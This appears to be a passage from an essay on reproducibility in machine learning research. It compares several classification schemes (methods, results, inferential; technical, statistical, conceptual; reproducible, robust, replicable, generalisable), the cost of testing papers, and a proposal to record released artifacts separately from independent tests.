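The Claerbout and ACM terminologies have no term for inferential reproducibility, which a high availability level most obviously fails to capture. The four faulty civil-war papers, for example, would pass a rerun but fail the inferential test. People can also accept the same numbers but disagree about what they mean. Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017) cites the debate that followed an attempt to replicate 100 psychology studies.

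A conclusion could pass all three tests and still be false, and Goodman and colleagues were concerned about people using these terms as a surrogate for "truth". *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) gives an example. Many studies have confirmed that the hippocampus, a part of the brain, is smaller on average in people with Alzheimer's disease. But if a systematic fault in these patients' brain scans distorted the measurements, all the studies could agree and be wrong.

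Methods reproducibility, as Goodman and colleagues define it, still depends on what the authors provide, so a paper could qualify before anyone had repeated the work. Later writers often treat it as a test. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* defines it as getting exactly the same results with the same data and tools, and considers it the only one of the three types that anyone can feasibly verify before publication. Results reproducibility takes more work to test because it requires a new study or, in computing, new code. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that different implementations of the same learning algorithm often perform quite differently. Testing inferential reproducibility can take little work if the data are public, since a reanalysis is enough, but it requires someone who knows the subject well.

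### New patients and new hospitals

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott et al., 2019) divides replicability into three kinds. A result is technically replicable if others can reproduce the published numbers exactly from the code and data. It is statistically replicable if it holds up in another sample of the same kind, and conceptually replicable if it holds up under new conditions that still fit the original paper's description of the effect.

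Colliot and colleagues adapt these categories to medical images. To test statistical reproducibility, a team keeps the code, lets the random numbers vary, and uses a new split of the data or more patients from the same population. To test conceptual reproducibility, it might use patients from other hospitals who have the same disorder but different backgrounds. Colliot and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. They add a fourth kind, measurement reproducibility, which concerns a single patient. For example, if a program measures the volume of a brain region, two scans of the same person should give nearly the same figure.

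The pneumonia models that failed at a second hospital show why the distinction between statistical and conceptual tests matters. As Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar recount in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, these models had AUCs of up to 0.931 on new images from the hospitals that supplied their training data. But neural networks could identify an image's hospital with over 99.95% accuracy. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the hospital was a clue to the diagnosis, and testing on more images from the same hospitals would not have exposed this.

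A statistical test on public data may only require retraining the model a few times. A conceptual test needs patient records from another hospital and permission to use them. Checking papers for signs of reproducibility takes much less work. McDermott and colleagues did this for over 100 health papers and found that the field compared poorly with more established areas of machine learning. *Image based prognosis in head and neck cancer using convolutional neural networks* later used similar categories as a checklist for earlier studies. A study met the technical standard mainly through its description, data and code, and the statistical one by reporting averages and uncertainty. Only the last category, generalizability, required a test on outside data. A checklist like this records whether authors prepared for a test or ran one themselves, so a good result does not mean that another team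 has confirmed the findings.

### Changing the code and the data separately

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, use a grid with a place for each combination of old and new code and data:

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same code and analysis | Reproducible | Replicable |
| Different code or analysis | Robust | Generalisable |

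A rerun repeats any faults in the code and data, and the grid helps with this weakness. In the invented paper with 600 duplicated images, the new method's lead would probably survive a reimplementation on the same images, making the result robust. The lead would disappear when someone ran the original code on new images, so the result would not be replicable. Together, the two tests would suggest that the fault is in the data. However, the first test requires writing new code, and the second requires collecting new images. The NeurIPS program that Pineau and colleagues describe concentrated on the rerun, the cell that takes the least work.

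*RecourseBench* applies the grid to 27 methods for telling people how to change an automated decision. Its table lists 18 as reproducible, seven as generalizable, two as robust and none as replicable. *RecourseBench* assigned these labels before running any experiments, according to which artifacts were available. "Generalizable" therefore means that testing a method required both different code and different data, not that its results generalize. The labels describe what was released rather than what was repeated, and the most impressive one goes to the methods with the fewest available artifacts.

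The creators did then check each method's claims as a separate step. They also measured how far new scores were from the published ones, using a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples:

$$CV^* = \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ is their mean and $s^*$ is an unbiased estimate of their standard deviation. Using $CV^*$ avoids an arbitrary line between success and failure, but the result needs careful interpretation. If the invented paper reports 94.0% accuracy and a rerun gives 93.5%, $CV^*$ is about 0.5%, which looks like excellent agreement even though the rerun eliminates the method's entire lead over the baseline. If the same two results are written as error rates of 6.0% and 6.5%, $CV^*$ rises to about 8%.

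### Checking the experiment as well as repeating it

Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar rank five kinds of test from weakest to strongest:

1. **Repeatability:** the original team runs its own experiment again.
2. **Dependent reproducibility:** other researchers use the original code and data, and check that the experiment was correctly implemented.
3. **Independent reproducibility:** other researchers rebuild the experiment from its description and make the same check.
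4. **Direct replicability:** other researchers keep the hypothesis and design but deliberately change the implementation, for example by using another dataset.
5. **Conceptual replicability:** other researchers test the same hypothesis with a new design.

Unusually, Desai and colleagues require a reproduction to include a check of the experiment. They use the term "external repeatability" when outsiders only run the code and get the same number, and they give this no more weight than a repeat by the original authors. They give little credit even to a gold-standard paper that runs with one command until somebody has examined the experiment. If correcting a mistake changes the conclusion, the reproduction has failed, even if the rerun matched the original numbers.

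In 2017, Just and colleagues reported that a program could identify people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy, and they released their code and part of their data. Verstynen and Kording later found data leakage: information from the held-out patients had influenced the choice of features, so the 91% was a substantial overestimate. The journal eventually retracted the paper.

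Such a check takes expertise and patience, and few people seem willing to do it unpaid. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper had come with code. According to Pineau and colleagues, the reviewers had looked at the code in only 2,255 of those cases, even though looking is much less work than an audit.

The table compares the names that the four schemes would give to the same tests. Some of the matches are approximate.

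| What the second team does | Goodman | McDermott | Pineau | Desai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the authors' code on their data | Methods | Technical | Reproducible | Dependent reproducibility, if the team checks the implementation |
| Writes new code for the same data | Results | No clear place | Robust | Independent reproducibility |
| Runs the authors' code on a similar sample | Results | Statistical | Replicable | Direct replicability |
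| Tests the hypothesis with a new design and new data | Inferential | Conceptual | Generalisable | Conceptual replicability |

Desai and colleagues think that when tests disagree, the higher one should generally take precedence. That is reasonable for judging whether a hypothesis is true, but less helpful for judging whether a particular paper is sound, because a new experiment could support the paper's hypothesis even if the paper's own result came entirely from leakage.

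### How much work the tests take

The work needed to test a paper's results depends partly on what its authors released. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, rated 918 papers by how much work they would leave to another team, scoring each on its implementation, data, settings and experimental procedure. Papers without code seldom had fuller documentation of other kinds, so teams that have to reimplement a method tend to have no better instructions than usual.

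Snelleman and colleagues then applied their ratings to the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues had tried to reproduce. Fourteen of the attempts, including some successful ones, had reached the 40-hour limit. Success was less common when the implementation (a correlation of −0.37) or the settings (−0.32) required more work. The correlations are moderate and the sample is small, but they suggest that releasing more makes a result easier to test, though not that it makes the result correct.

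### A standard for each kind of claim

Hancox-Li argues in *Beyond Methods Reproducibility in Machine Learning* that a result should survive changes that ought not to matter to the paper's claim, so the tests needed depend on that claim. If a paper claims only that a method can work, a successful rerun may be enough. If it claims that the method is better than its rivals on a whole class of problems, other researchers should compare the methods on a representative sample of those problems, with similar effort spent on tuning each one. A scientific hypothesis about the world needs still more varied tests.

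One of Hancox-Li's examples is a study that predicted poverty from satellite images. If the study was meant to measure how well those particular images predict poverty, rerunning the code on them is a fair test. If it was meant to show that aerial images in general can predict poverty, another team needs to try different images. The files and the published score are the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from an availability level which test is missing.

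Hancox-Li acknowledges that papers often leave the scope of their claims unclear, so anyone applying the standard must first decide what the authors meant. Authors also have reason to claim a broad scope in the abstract and fall back on a narrower one if a test fails. Hancox-Li suggests that they could state the scope when they register their plans. This would take far less work than the tests and would make it clear in advance which tests count.

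### Eight subjects under one word

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. They sorted the papers by their main concern:

| Topic | Main question | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Can the authors get their own result again? | 12.9% |
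| Reproducibility | Can another team get it with the authors' code and data? | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Can another team get it with different code or data? | 15.8% |
| Adaptability | Does the original code work about as well on new data? | 4.0% |
| Model selection | How can researchers tell which model is better? | 19.8% |
| Label and data quality | Are the labels consistent and mostly correct? | 4.0% |
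| Meta and incentives | What encourages or discourages rigorous research? | 13.9% |
| Maintainability | Does the system still work as people, code and data change? | 12.9% |

The first three topics, which come from ACM's definitions, account for fewer than half the papers. The most common topic, model selection, is about how to make a fair comparison, which releasing files does not ensure. Releasing data does not ensure its quality either. If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a reported accuracy of 99% should be treated with suspicion, even if anyone can download the labels and reproduce the result.

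A single scale therefore has to leave most of these subjects out or combine things that vary independently. Maintainability is especially awkward because it concerns change over time, while a level is usually a snapshot. Adaptability has the opposite problem of being barely studied, although it is what Tatman and colleagues' practitioner wants to know. (Even its definition is unsettled. The table in the paper has the original authors trying their code on new data, whereas the text has another team doing it.)

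Raff and colleagues put the first three topics in order. They argue that if a team cannot get a result with the original code, there is no special reason to expect success with new code. Desai and colleagues disagree and would let a successful independent reproduction outweigh a failed dependent one. A case that Plesser takes from Patil and colleagues supports this view. The released code and data were incomplete or incorrect, but an independent group reproduced the original results with new code. Raff and colleagues' order is a sensible expectation, but a paper can pass a later test without passing an earlier one.

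### Released and tested, side by side

The simplest way to distinguish what was released from what was repeated is to record them separately. In *Position*, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose something close to this, with separate entries for the software, logs and recomputed scores. ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge also records a test. A fuller record could have one column for what the authors released and another for what other people have tried.

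The first paper in the table is the invented one with the duplicated images. The second is also invented and makes a similar claim about another method.

| | What was released | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | Text, code and data | **Rerun:** one team, both scores matched exactly. **Reimplementation:** not attempted. **Other images:** not attempted. |
| Second paper | Text, code and data | **Rerun:** one team, both scores slightly lower, but the new method still led. **Reimplementation:** one team, the new method led. **Other images:** two collections, the new method led on one and tied on the other. |

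Both papers are R4 in the 2021 numbering and medium on Tatman and colleagues' scale. Only the first has an exact match, but nobody has run a test on it that would expose the duplicates. The second has better evidence behind it, and its advantage is known to have disappeared on one collection.

The entries in the second column should not be combined into a score, because "not attempted" and "failed" mean different things, and one kind of success does not guarantee another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes researchers using Eve, a robot scientist, to test claims from the cancer biology literature. They found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 statements, but evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22.

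Each entry also needs a date, the team's name and a link to its report, so that readers can judge a failure for themselves. Somebody has to keep the record up to date, which is more work than assigning a level once. The second column will usually be empty when a paper first appears. A conference deciding whether to accept the paper can look at the files and perhaps rerun the code, but the more demanding tests have to wait until other researchers think the result is worth testing.
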